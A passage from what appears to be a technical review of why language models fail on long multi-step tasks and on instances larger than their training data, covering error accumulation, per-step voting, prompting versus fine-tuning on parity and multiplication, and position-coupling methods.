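Podstawski attributes that miss to errors concentrated in a few difficult graphs. If a model makes eight errors across ten graphs of 25 steps each, nine runs succeed when all the errors fall on one graph, but only two succeed when they fall on eight different graphs. Step accuracy is the same in both cases. Qwen's results on breadth-first search look like the first case. It failed on 7 of the 150 graphs and made about 115 wrong choices. If those all came from the failed graphs, it was wrong at about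 16 of 25 steps on each. Llama failed on 4 graphs and made about 4 wrong choices.

These counts come from the step-accuracy test, in which every state was correct, so Qwen's own earlier mistakes can't explain the cluster. Something about the graphs must have caused it, possibly the length of their descriptions. Podstawski limited inputs for the two searches to 1,024 tokens, and Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so descriptions of the densest graphs may not have fitted.

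On Prim and Borůvka, some step errors may also have had no effect on the final score, which compares sets of edges regardless of the order in which the model picked them. The step score counts a correct edge picked at the wrong step as an error.

Step accuracy also varied within a run. In Llama's failed Borůvka runs, the first wrong action came on average at step 21 of about 24. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the average would have been near step 9. In failed Dijkstra runs, the first wrong action came at about step 4. Average step accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies between graphs or between stages of a run, so it can't replace a test on complete runs.

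### Perfect operations, failed expressions

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* reports an experiment that seems to rule out accumulating errors. The task is to simplify nested arithmetic expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9, so only 118 different operations can occur. Stechly and colleagues tested five models, from Llama3-8b to GPT-4-Turbo, on all 118, and every model got all of them right. Yet when GPT-4-Turbo was given worked examples and had to simplify expressions of 1 to 29 operations, its accuracy fell quickly with length and averaged 50.4%. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the model could perform the steps but had not learned the algorithm from the demonstrations.

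This argument is weakest in how it defines a step. To simplify a long expression, the model must find the innermost brackets, pick out the two numbers and the operator, calculate the result, and copy the rest of the expression correctly. The 118-operation test covers only the calculation. Dziri and colleagues make the same distinction in their proof for multiplication, where each step involves selecting the numbers and then multiplying them, and either part can fail.

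Occasional errors in selecting and rewriting would be enough to produce the average accuracy that Stechly and colleagues measured. If the model got each operation right 95% of the time, its accuracy over expressions of 1 to 29 operations would average 51%, almost exactly their result. When they added to the prompt that every intermediate result has a single digit, the average rose to 69.3%, which corresponds to about 97% per operation. These averages don't prove that errors accumulated at a constant rate, because a sudden drop in accuracy at some length could produce the same figures.

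Results on the other tasks that Stechly and colleagues scaled up are easier to explain by a chance of error at each step. With Wei and colleagues' exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with one to four coin flips, made occasional mistakes on longer ones, and fell below 90% accuracy only at 31 flips. This task requires little search and no rewriting, and an accuracy of 99.7% per flip would be enough to produce this decline.

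The model averaged only 51.1% when joining the last letters of up to 20 words. Its answers for long lists still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. This suggests that the model could find each letter but failed to combine them correctly. Stechly and colleagues read this as a sign that the exemplars had taught the model a style of answer instead of a procedure.

Some evidence supports that view. Exemplars with incorrect chains of thought worked almost as well as those with correct ones (96.8% versus 98.9% on coin flips, and 48.2% versus 51.1% on letters). GPT-4-Turbo evidently relied on abilities it already had in these two tasks. But a model can do so and still make errors that accumulate, so this finding doesn't rule out either explanation.

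A direct test would be to show the model a correctly simplified expression at each stage and ask for the complete next line. If it got about 95% of lines right at every length, accumulated errors would explain the failures. If it got nearly all of them right, Stechly and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. If it wrote the next line reliably for short expressions but not for long ones, that would mean the steps themselves get harder as instances grow.

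### Does step accuracy fall during a run?

To tell whether steps get harder during a run, one has to measure the error rate at each point, because whole-run accuracy declines with length even if the error rate is constant. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports only the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

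All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error. Per-turn accuracy instead fell as the runs went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two causes: the growing length of the text the model has to read, and a tendency to make further mistakes after earlier ones, which they call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

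Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Accuracy fell further as more errors were planted in the earlier answers, even in the largest models. Planted errors did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before answering, but ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma3 models.

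Sinha and colleagues plant errors in the history while keeping the task the same, because in observational data the effect of earlier errors can be confused with the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A failed edit may make the next one harder, or it may just be a sign that the task was already hard. Qwen's difficult graphs would produce the same pattern without any self-conditioning.

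Sinha and colleagues also looked for the part of the step that fails, which bears on the dispute about the 118 operations. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Tests of isolated operations can therefore miss errors that appear only when a model combines the operations and keeps track of a result. They used only prompted models, and they note that fine-tuning on the task might change the outcome.

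Some steps do keep a stable error rate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found this by scoring several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B processed 20 different ledgers of 400 records each. For each record it wrote a running count, the record's code and the sum of two numbers, or flagged the record as a duplicate if its code had appeared before.

| Part of the step | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
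|---|---|---|
| Running count | None | None |
| Code and sum of the current record | About 0.4% of steps | Not clearly higher |
| Recognising duplicates (first errors only) | 0.19% of steps | 1.1% of steps |

The model stayed accurate on the parts that needed only the current record or the previous line. It got worse at recognising duplicates because the ledger contained more codes it could confuse, and because some repeats came 150 or 300 records after the original. When the repeat came 5 or 40 records after the original, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on.

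Algorithmic tasks also differ in whether their steps get harder as instances grow. Parity is like the running count, so its steps could in principle stay equally easy on longer strings. In a graph search without a separate list of visited nodes, the model has to recognise a node from far back in the trace, as with a duplicate record. These steps would get harder on larger graphs even if the model had learned the procedure perfectly.

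The running count was fragile under other conditions. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval secretly added 10 to one of the model's counts. In every run, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This was purely a propagation error, since each later addition of 1 was correct. When every message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

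Agents that use tools recover from some of their errors, but not many. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model judged that Qwen3-8B later repaired 19% of its wrong steps and fully recovered in 14% of the runs that contained a wrong step. Wang and colleagues used a language model to help examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent acted on such evidence and succeeded, so it overstates how often agents ignore it.

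### Voting and checking at each step

If errors are random, asking the model several times and taking a vote can make each step far more reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling answers to a single step until one leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

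1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power T gives the accuracy of the whole run. The following values assume p = 0.99 and independent votes.

| Required lead | 100 steps | 400 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 96% | 0% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can flatten the accuracy curve with moderate compute per step.

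Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks are moved one at a time between three pegs and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, the general strategy, the current position and the last move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Each call started afresh, so no history of errors could build up. They accepted an answer only when it led by three votes, and threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted because these were wrong more often. The system made all the moves without an error.

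This was possible because the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, and because different samples seldom made the same mistake. In two trial passes over 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, errors coincided somewhat more often than expected by chance, and one step needed 18 rounds, but every step eventually reached the right answer.

Voting on complete solutions is much less effective, because long answers rarely match exactly. When Stechly and colleagues sampled five Blocksworld plans per problem, all five were different for most problems, so the final plan was chosen at random. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 24.5% with voting and 40.6% without it.

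Sinha and colleagues took a vote at each turn among several answers sampled from Gemma3 12B, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would have needed, but accuracy improved only slightly. Every sample was based on the same history, including any earlier errors, so the samples may have tended to be wrong on the same turns. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, keeping it accurate for more turns. This suits a running total, where the model needs only the last value, but not a task like Serval's ledger.

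Voting can also fail when every call starts afresh. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used the same voting scheme on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. Its solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than a large Hanoi puzzle needs. The table gives the share of puzzles that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved over 50 runs.

| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) |
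|---|---|---|
| One isolated call per move | 14% | 0% |
| The same, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| Voting with lookahead | 100% | 56% |

If voting had made every move equally reliable, 76% at 143 moves would imply about 72% at 168. The actual figure was 16%, because the errors were concentrated on particular moves. The model got most moves right almost every time, but from n = 12 a few had error rates above 50%. On those moves, most votes are wrong, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on any move, which helps explain why voting worked there.

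Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to let the model look further ahead when its votes on a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the method counts what each sequence implies for the disputed move. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise the move. Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but raised it on the hardest ones.

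Asking a model to check its own work is a less dependable remedy. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new addition. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode improved very little and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Length also affects language models that grade the runs of tool-using agents. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), they locate the first error less reliably in the longest runs, and this accuracy drops more than their accuracy at judging individual steps.

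Even an imperfect check can help if it catches errors early. In an illustrative calculation by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. With no correction, about 10% of runs complete 100 steps without a fatal error. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% do.

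## Instances larger than any in the examples or training data

Fine-tuned models usually do better than prompted ones at the sizes in their training data, but this advantage often disappears on larger instances. When the task is to track a coin through a long series of flips, a model prompted with a few short traces does better than the same model fine-tuned on traces alone. The comparison depends on the task and the format of the traces, and both methods fail on long multiplication.

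### Three techniques in six combinations

Most of the evidence for a reversal comes from a 2022 study in which Anil and colleagues tested fine-tuning, exemplars and traces separately and together. They used LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on parity and short Boolean programs. They rated each combination by its accuracy in and out of range and by whether larger models did better. A "nontrivial" result is better than guessing but not near-perfect.

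| Method | In range | Out of range | Better with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Exemplars with answers only | Poor | Poor | No |
| Answer-only fine-tuning, with exemplars in the prompt | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Trace fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Exemplars with traces | Nontrivial | Nontrivial | Yes |
| Trace fine-tuning, with exemplars in the prompt | Near-perfect | Near-perfect, depending on the task | Yes |

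For answer-only fine-tuning, they trained four models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters until accuracy on lengths in the training range stopped improving. The training strings for parity had 10 to 21 bits according to the main text and 3 to 20 according to the appendix. The longest test strings had 40 bits, about twice the maximum in training by either account. The programs had 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in the tests, and nearly every line used the result of an earlier one.

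All four models were perfect or nearly perfect on sizes within the training range. Accuracy fell quickly on larger instances, and the largest model failed in the same way as the smallest. On programs longer than eight lines, the models still scored above chance, but probably did so mostly without running the program. Anil and colleagues checked this by training another model on programs with shuffled lines. That model couldn't work through the lines in order, but it could still use clues such as the number of "and" operations, since a program with many of them is more likely to end in False. On programs longer than those in training, the models trained on intact programs did about as well as the one trained on shuffled programs.

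Models fine-tuned on traces also had trouble with larger instances. Nye and colleagues had reported modest length generalization on arithmetic with traces, but traces did not solve the problem on parity and programs, and the later CLRS-Text model, also trained on traces, barely generalized to larger instances.

### Counting ones instead of tracking parity

A model that answers in one pass has to handle all the bits at once. It can count the ones and then recall whether that number is odd or even, which works for any count that appeared often enough in training. But if the model has learned the answer for each count separately, knowing that 14 is even doesn't help with a string of 22 ones.

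In a test of parity, Anil and colleagues fixed the length of every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones, and the test strings had 1 to 30. Because every test string had a familiar length, unfamiliar positions could not cause errors. A model that had learned to flip its answer each time it read a 1 would have handled all the strings equally well. But accuracy was 100% only on strings with 10 to 20 ones, and on the rest it was, on average, no better than guessing.

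Outside the range, accuracy swung between nearly 100% and 0%, because the models tended to give one constant answer when a string had many more ones than zeros, or the reverse. For example, a model that answered correctly for counts up to 20 and said "odd" for every larger count would score 100% on 21, 0% on 22, and continue alternating.

| Ones in the string | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
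| Correct answer | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |
| Model's answer | odd | even | odd | odd | odd | odd |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who tested this model only on strings with 21 and 23 ones would conclude that it generalized perfectly. When size means the number of bits, accuracy no longer swings, because about half of random strings of a given length have an odd number of ones, so a constant answer scores about 50%.

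Accuracy also fell less sharply out of range when Anil and colleagues varied the number of bits. Counting may explain this too, because a random 24-bit string has 12 ones on average, which is also a common count in strings of 20 or 21 bits. A model that counts can therefore get many slightly longer strings right without having learned a method that works at every length.

On programs, the models seemed to use a different parallel method, in which they worked out every variable whose inputs were already known, then the variables that depended on those, and so on. The number of rounds this takes is the depth of the program's computation graph. Anil and colleagues trained a model with 255 million parameters on varied programs of up to 16 lines. During training, it learned to solve shallow programs first, even long ones. Its accuracy at each depth was about the same on programs with 20 operations,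 more than any in training, as on shorter programs. The chain-like programs in the main experiment got deeper with almost every added line, so longer ones soon had unfamiliar depths, which is why the models failed on them so quickly.

### Why traces did not fix the problem

Trace fine-tuning failed because the model had difficulty finding the next input bit. Counting can't explain the failure, since a model that writes out the running parity needs only the last entry in its trace and one new bit at each step.

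In the parity data, the trace came straight after the input, so to write the next entry for an n-bit string, the model had to look back about n tokens to find the matching bit. A model trained on strings of up to 21 bits never had to look back much further than 21 tokens, but a 40-bit string requires it to look back about 40. LaMDA's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, relies on learned adjustments for the distance between tokens. The adjustments for long distances get little or no training when the strings are short.

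Another possible cause was the end-of-text marker, since earlier research had found that models trained to produce it tend to stop too soon on longer sequences.

Anil and colleagues addressed both possibilities by padding both ends of the input and of the trace with dummy tokens. Every instance then had the same total length, and the matching bit was always the same distance away, so a single fixed distance would have worked for strings of any length. Accuracy on long strings improved, but large errors remained.

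On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes in the first few entries of the trace, although they had written entries at those positions many times for shorter strings. If the error rate per entry had been constant, the fifth entry would have been as reliable for a 40-bit string as for a 15-bit one. The extra bits later in the input evidently interfered with steps that did not need them.

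To test this, Anil and colleagues hid the tokens that a step did not need. They trained four models, all with padding, under the conditions sketched here for the input 1 1 0 1 1. In the sketch, the model has written three entries and must write the fourth, which is 1.

```
nothing hidden    input: 1 1 0 1 1    trace so far: 1 0 0
trace hidden      input: 1 1 0 1 1    trace so far: x x 0
input hidden      input: x x x 1 x    trace so far: 1 0 0
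both hidden       input: x x x 1 x    trace so far: x x 0
```

The model generalized perfectly to longer strings when both kinds of distracting token were hidden. Distracting tokens in the input did more harm than those in the trace.

The result separates selecting the right bits in a parity step from combining them. A transformer can easily learn to combine two bits in a way that works at every length, but learning from short strings which bits to select is much harder. Hiding the distractors shows where the difficulty is, but it isn't a practical remedy because someone has to know the algorithm to decide what to hide. The same distinction matters in the dispute over whether errors on long arithmetic expressions come from the calculation or from finding and copying the numbers.

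### Accuracy in range does not predict accuracy out of range

Anil and colleagues found that a model's performance on instance sizes within the training range does not predict its performance on larger ones, although in many machine learning tasks the model that does best on familiar data also does best on unfamiliar data. They trained parity models with the same architecture and data but different learning rates and batch sizes. The models had about the same loss on lengths within the training range, but their accuracy on longer strings differed greatly. Larger learning rates tended to give better results on the longer strings.

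Someone who tunes a model on instances of the training sizes therefore cannot tell which run will generalize to longer ones. They could choose a run by testing on longer instances, but the chosen model would then have to solve still longer ones to show that it generalizes beyond the sizes used for selection.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to follow nested brackets of one type, with no limit on depth. After each bracket, the model had to list every symbol that could legally come next. They trained on up to 32 pairs of brackets and tested on up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding (the way a transformer represents the order of tokens), with five training runs each. Only one of the 135 runs stayed above 90% accuracy at every input size.

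That single success shows that a transformer of this kind can learn the rule from short examples. Researchers who trained each architecture only once would very probably have concluded that it can't. Reports that a fine-tuned model fails on larger instances, including those on parity, are therefore evidence of what ordinary training tends to produce rather than of what a transformer could learn.

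### When a few short traces do better

For the prompted tests of parity, Anil and colleagues used the coin-flip story, with exemplars that looked roughly like this:

```
input    The coin is heads up. (3) Ana flips. (2) Ben doesn't flip. (1) Cal flips.
trace    (3) Ana flips, so tails. (2) Ben doesn't flip, so tails. (1) Cal flips, so heads.
```

Given a few exemplars of three or four steps, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could follow the same template for up to 20 flips. Its accuracy fell as the number of flips grew but stayed well above chance, whereas fine-tuned models failed abruptly.

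However, long instances are easier in the coin story than in the bit strings because each flip has its own number and name, which the model copies into its trace. To find the next flip after number 7, it can look for number 6 instead of counting back a certain distance. Language models get a lot of practice at this kind of matching in pretraining. The bit strings had no labels, and the fine-tuned models could not find the right bit. The prompted model's success may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the exemplars. Numbering the flips up instead of down made no significant difference.

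Anil and colleagues made the fairest comparison by fine-tuning the 128-billion-parameter model on the coin story, with traces but no exemplars. The fine-tuned model beat the prompted one on shorter instances but did worse on the longest ones. Because the model, task and trace format were the same, this is evidence that the ranking can reverse with instance size. Training on short instances apparently weakened an ability that the model had before.

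They then combined the methods by putting exemplars in the prompt during both fine-tuning and testing. On the coin story, this gave the best results, in and out of range. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant through the trace, so the remaining failures looked like ordinary accumulated errors. In the model trained without exemplars, the error rate jumped once the instances were longer than those in training.

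The combination did not help with longer programs, where fine-tuned models did about equally well with and without exemplars. The trace for this task was a copy of the program with a comment after each line giving the variable's new value. Anil and colleagues suggest that exemplars preserve length generalization that a model already has but can't create it. The pretrained model could already follow long coin stories, but it was much weaker on long programs and had to learn to handle them from short ones.

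They tested this idea by fine-tuning with exemplars on a more artificial version of the coin task, in a format that the pretrained model handled badly. The model then failed on long instances, as it had with programs. This supports their explanation, because the task was still parity and only the format had changed. But they tested only one alternative format and left a systematic study of prompt styles to others.

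Anil and colleagues conclude that prompting can teach some skills better than fine-tuning can, even with unlimited training data. Their results support a narrower claim, because prompting outperformed fine-tuning on one task, in a format that suited the model, at lengths of up to 20 steps. It's also unclear how much the model learned from the exemplars. In a later study, *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well on coin flips with incorrect chains of thought as with correct ones, so exemplars may mainly prompt a model to use a procedure it had already learned.

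### Multiplication, where both methods fail

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems of every size they could afford. The answer-only data covered factors of up to four digits, as long as the product of their lengths was at most 9. This allowed 4-digit by 2-digit and 3-digit by 3-digit problems but not 4-digit by 3-digit ones. They held back 10% of the roughly 1.8 million possible problems for validation and another 10% for testing. They stopped at 3-digit by 2-digit problems for trace fine-tuning, which cost far more per example.

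Both models were nearly perfect on new problems of the trained sizes. On larger ones, the answer-only model's accuracy dropped sharply and the trace model failed entirely.

As with parity, the steps must have become unreliable when the input was longer, because the errors added by having more steps are too few to explain such a sudden failure. A 3-digit by 2-digit multiplication needs six single-digit products, and a 3-digit by 3-digit one needs nine. If a model solves 99% of the smaller problems and makes errors at a constant rate per product, it should still solve about 98.5% of the larger ones. Adding up the partial products makes the larger problem somewhat harder, but not enough to account for the difference.

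Dziri and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks. The first was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. From the list 4 1 −2 5, for example, the best choice is 4 and 5. They trained GPT-3 on lists of up to five numbers and tested it on lists of six to ten. The second task was a logic puzzle about the owners of a row of houses, with training on puzzles of up to four houses and four attributes. On both tasks, GPT-3 did very well at the sizes covered in training and poorly at larger ones, with or without traces.

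The paper's main text gives about 142,000 training examples for the lists and 41,000 for the puzzles, but the appendix swaps the two numbers. The main text is probably right, because there are 177,155 lists of one to five integers from −5 to 5, and 80% of that is about 142,000.

Models sometimes begin to generalize long after their accuracy on the training data has levelled off, a phenomenon called grokking. Dziri and colleagues tested for this on multiplication with 60 passes through the answer-only data and 40 through the traces, but saw no improvement on larger problems. To test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused the failure, they also trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on about 90 million problems, with one token per digit. It did badly even on 3-digit by 3-digit problems, which were within its training range, so the test doesn't settle whether tokenization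 affects generalization to larger sizes.

They propose that the models match parts of a problem to calculations from their training data. To test this, they counted how often the exact sequence of operations leading to each intermediate value in a solution appeared in that data. Matches were much more frequent for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, since problems with common sub-calculations may also be easier for other reasons. But it is consistent with the sudden failure at larger sizes, where fewer complete calculations have a match in the training data.

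When Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-4 exemplars with traces, it was more accurate at most sizes, on all three tasks, than with answer-only exemplars or none. Its accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew, so exemplars with traces aren't enough for reliable length generalization. GPT-4 and the fine-tuned GPT-3 are different models, so these results can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning was better.

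The format of the traces probably made multiplication harder than coin flips. A coin-flip step is equally simple in a story of any length. The multiplication exemplar works out each partial product digit by digit but adds them all in one line. For 35 × 90, this means adding 0 and 3,150. A five-digit multiplier gives five partial products, each with up to six digits before shifting, and the exemplar doesn't show how to add them column by column. This addition gets harder as the problem grows, as did the step in a chain-of-thought prompt that required models to join all the last letters of a list at once.

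A more explicit prompt might therefore work better. Zhou, Nova and colleagues' algorithmic prompt for multiplication solved most test problems, but only at one digit beyond its longest example.

### New combinations of facts and rules

Tests by Lampinen and Chaudhry also give some support for prompting. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally used information more flexibly when it was in the context than when the model had been fine-tuned on it. The difference was largest for reversed statements about fictional celebrities. The training text might give a person's name followed by a description, such as the film they directed, and the test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name. The model was almost always right with the whole data set in its context, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose the name of another celebrity whose description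 had come before the name in the training data. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence. Like counting on the parity task, this shortcut worked on the training data but failed on the test questions.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. It was still clear for simple deductions, such as concluding that all A are C from the facts that all A are B and all B are C. It almost disappeared for questions about a category when the only fact given was the larger category it belonged to. With a smaller version of the model, fine-tuning did better than context on some tests, including deductions. Accuracy with the data in context dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented ones.

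One preliminary experiment came closer to an algorithmic task. The researchers invented a procedure that resembles taking a derivative in calculus. For example, it turns 35^x into x^35 and "sin" into "meep", and it has a rule for products. Applied to 35^x × sin(x), the procedure gives

sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x).

The examples covered some combinations of functions, and the model had to apply the rules to others. Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its accuracy hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

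This experiment gives little information about larger instances. Every problem combined just two functions, so size did not vary. New combinations were about as easy as familiar ones, so the test did not separate generalization from ordinary accuracy. The score measured the output's overlap with the correct text, so an answer with one wrong symbol could still score highly.

With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better when a sentence naming the types of function involved came before each answer. Placing the same sentence after the answer had no such benefit. This suggests that the sentence helped because the model wrote it before answering, as with a chain of thought, rather than because it added information during training.

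In-context learning does not always generalize better than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two methods generalized equally well when the rules of an artificial grammar changed. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one English sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalized better to new data. The researchers suspect that some models had already seen parts of MNLI in pretraining, which makes this result hard to interpret.

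### Results with newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of the 2022 experiments with more recent models. Neither compares fine-tuning to exemplars that include traces in a single model, so neither directly replicates the coin-flip result.

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 strings of up to 40 nested brackets of 30 types. After each bracket, the model had to give the closing bracket that matched the most recent bracket still open, or a star if nothing was open. Accuracy was high at the training lengths but close to 50% on strings of 20,480 brackets.

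The longer test strings also had a different pattern. After a few opening brackets, they repeated a single pair over and over:

```
input     [  (  )  (  )  (  )  ...
target    ]  )  ]  )  ]  )  ]  ...
```

Half of the targets in the repeated part depend only on the preceding bracket, while the rest depend on the square bracket at the beginning of the string. A model that got the first half right and the rest wrong would score almost exactly 50%. The result therefore looks like another failure to find the right token in a long input, although the average alone can't prove it. The change of pattern may also have contributed, so length may not explain the whole drop.

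Altabaa and colleagues tested prompting on five general models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task in words and gave three examples of size 12 with answers but no working. The test instances ranged from size 8 to 128, with 128 instances at each size. A model counted as solving a task if it scored at least 90% at the largest size after an adjustment for guessing. On parity, this means a raw accuracy of at least 95%.

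With their reasoning modes switched off, the models solved only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether every bit is a one or whether a graph contains a particular edge. None solved parity, binary addition or finding out whether a path connects two nodes. This matches the 2022 rating for exemplars with answers only. Unclear instructions probably didn't cause the failures, because the prompts defined each task and gave examples.

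With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, more than ten times the size of the examples in the prompt. The exceptions were binary addition, nested brackets and a task that required looking up three positions in a list. The researchers think the unusual answer format explains the failures on brackets. Since the examples contained no worked steps, GPT-5 must have supplied the procedures itself. Its success is evidence that writing out steps helps on larger instances, but not that GPT-5 can learn a new procedure from short traces.

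Altabaa and colleagues also found a task where training beat prompting on larger instances. The task, called majority, is to decide whether at least half the bits in a string are ones. With the best choice of architecture, small transformers trained from scratch on strings of 8 to 32 bits solved it at every tested length up to 256. None of the five general models solved it at 128 bits without reasoning.

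Majority and parity both depend only on how many ones a string contains. For majority, a model can compare the share of ones with one half, which works at any length. For parity, it has to distinguish every count from the next, and answers learned for counts up to 20 don't help at 21. A parallel method that fails on parity beyond the training range is therefore a correct general solution to majority. Which method does better on larger instances thus depends partly on the task. Fine-tuning can generalize well when the easiest pattern in the short examples also holds for long ones, and it tends to fail when that pattern holds only at the sizes in the training data.

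## Training methods that extend accuracy to larger instances

Most methods for extending accuracy to larger instances change the training so that the easiest pattern to learn from short examples is also correct on long ones. Some renumber token positions or rewrite the trace. Others change which correct steps the model sees during training, or which exemplars come with each problem. The largest gains, to about two to six times the longest training length, come from small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. There is much less evidence for pretrained language models.

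### Giving related tokens the same position number

Anil and colleagues' trace-trained models had trouble finding the next input bit on longer parity strings, partly because its distance from the trace grows with the string. Position coupling avoids this by giving the same position number to tokens that belong together. The string 0 1 0 1 has the running parity 0 1 1 0, and its tokens get these numbers:

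```
token      0 1 0 1  =  0 1 1 0
ordinary   1 2 3 4  5  6 7 8 9
coupled    2 3 4 5  1  2 3 4 5
```

With coupled numbers, the model looks for the input bit whose number is one higher than that of the last token it wrote. This rule is the same for 4 bits and 100. Short training strings would still never include the high numbers, so the numbering starts at a random point in each training example. A 10-bit string might be numbered 61 to 70.

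Two teams independently proposed position coupling in 2024, one of them under the name Abacus. After training on sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits, their models could add 100-digit numbers. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) applied position coupling with traces to harder tasks.

On parity, Cho and colleagues' 25-million-parameter model was nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 bits, the longest that its 101 position numbers allowed. With the same traces, models that used FIRE (a learned function of the distance between tokens) or no position encoding stayed accurate up to about 35 bits. Without traces, accuracy fell to 50% on strings only slightly longer than those in training. Cho and colleagues show the training lengths as a shaded band on their accuracy graph without giving figures, so the 100 bits can't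 be expressed as an exact multiple of the training length.

Adding a list of numbers needs two sets of position numbers, one for the digit's place and one for the number it belongs to. Here is 57 + 48 + 96, with a trace of running totals whose digits are in reverse order:

```
token     0 5 7 + 0 4 8 + 0 9 6 = 0 0 0 > 7 5 0 > 5 0 1 > 1 0 2
place     4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 4 3 2 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4
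number    1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 4
```

The totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. To produce 201, the model adds the two numbers labelled 3, which are 96 and 105. Each step combines one number from the question with one running total, however long the list is. Without the trace, the model would have to read a digit from every number in the list at once.

The training problems had 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, and the tests had up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. The main model, with 63 million parameters, scored at least 67.8% at every combination of sizes, and the best of 12 configurations scored at least 90%. The 90% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers compared the configurations on the same test sizes. It is still high, because the largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means about one error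 in 10,000 tokens. With the same trace but no coupling, the models could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits.

Models generalized further when trained on a wider range of sizes, with up to 13 numbers of 13 digits instead of up to 7 numbers of 7 digits. Increasing the number of training problems from 20,000 to 10 million without changing their sizes left accuracy about the same.

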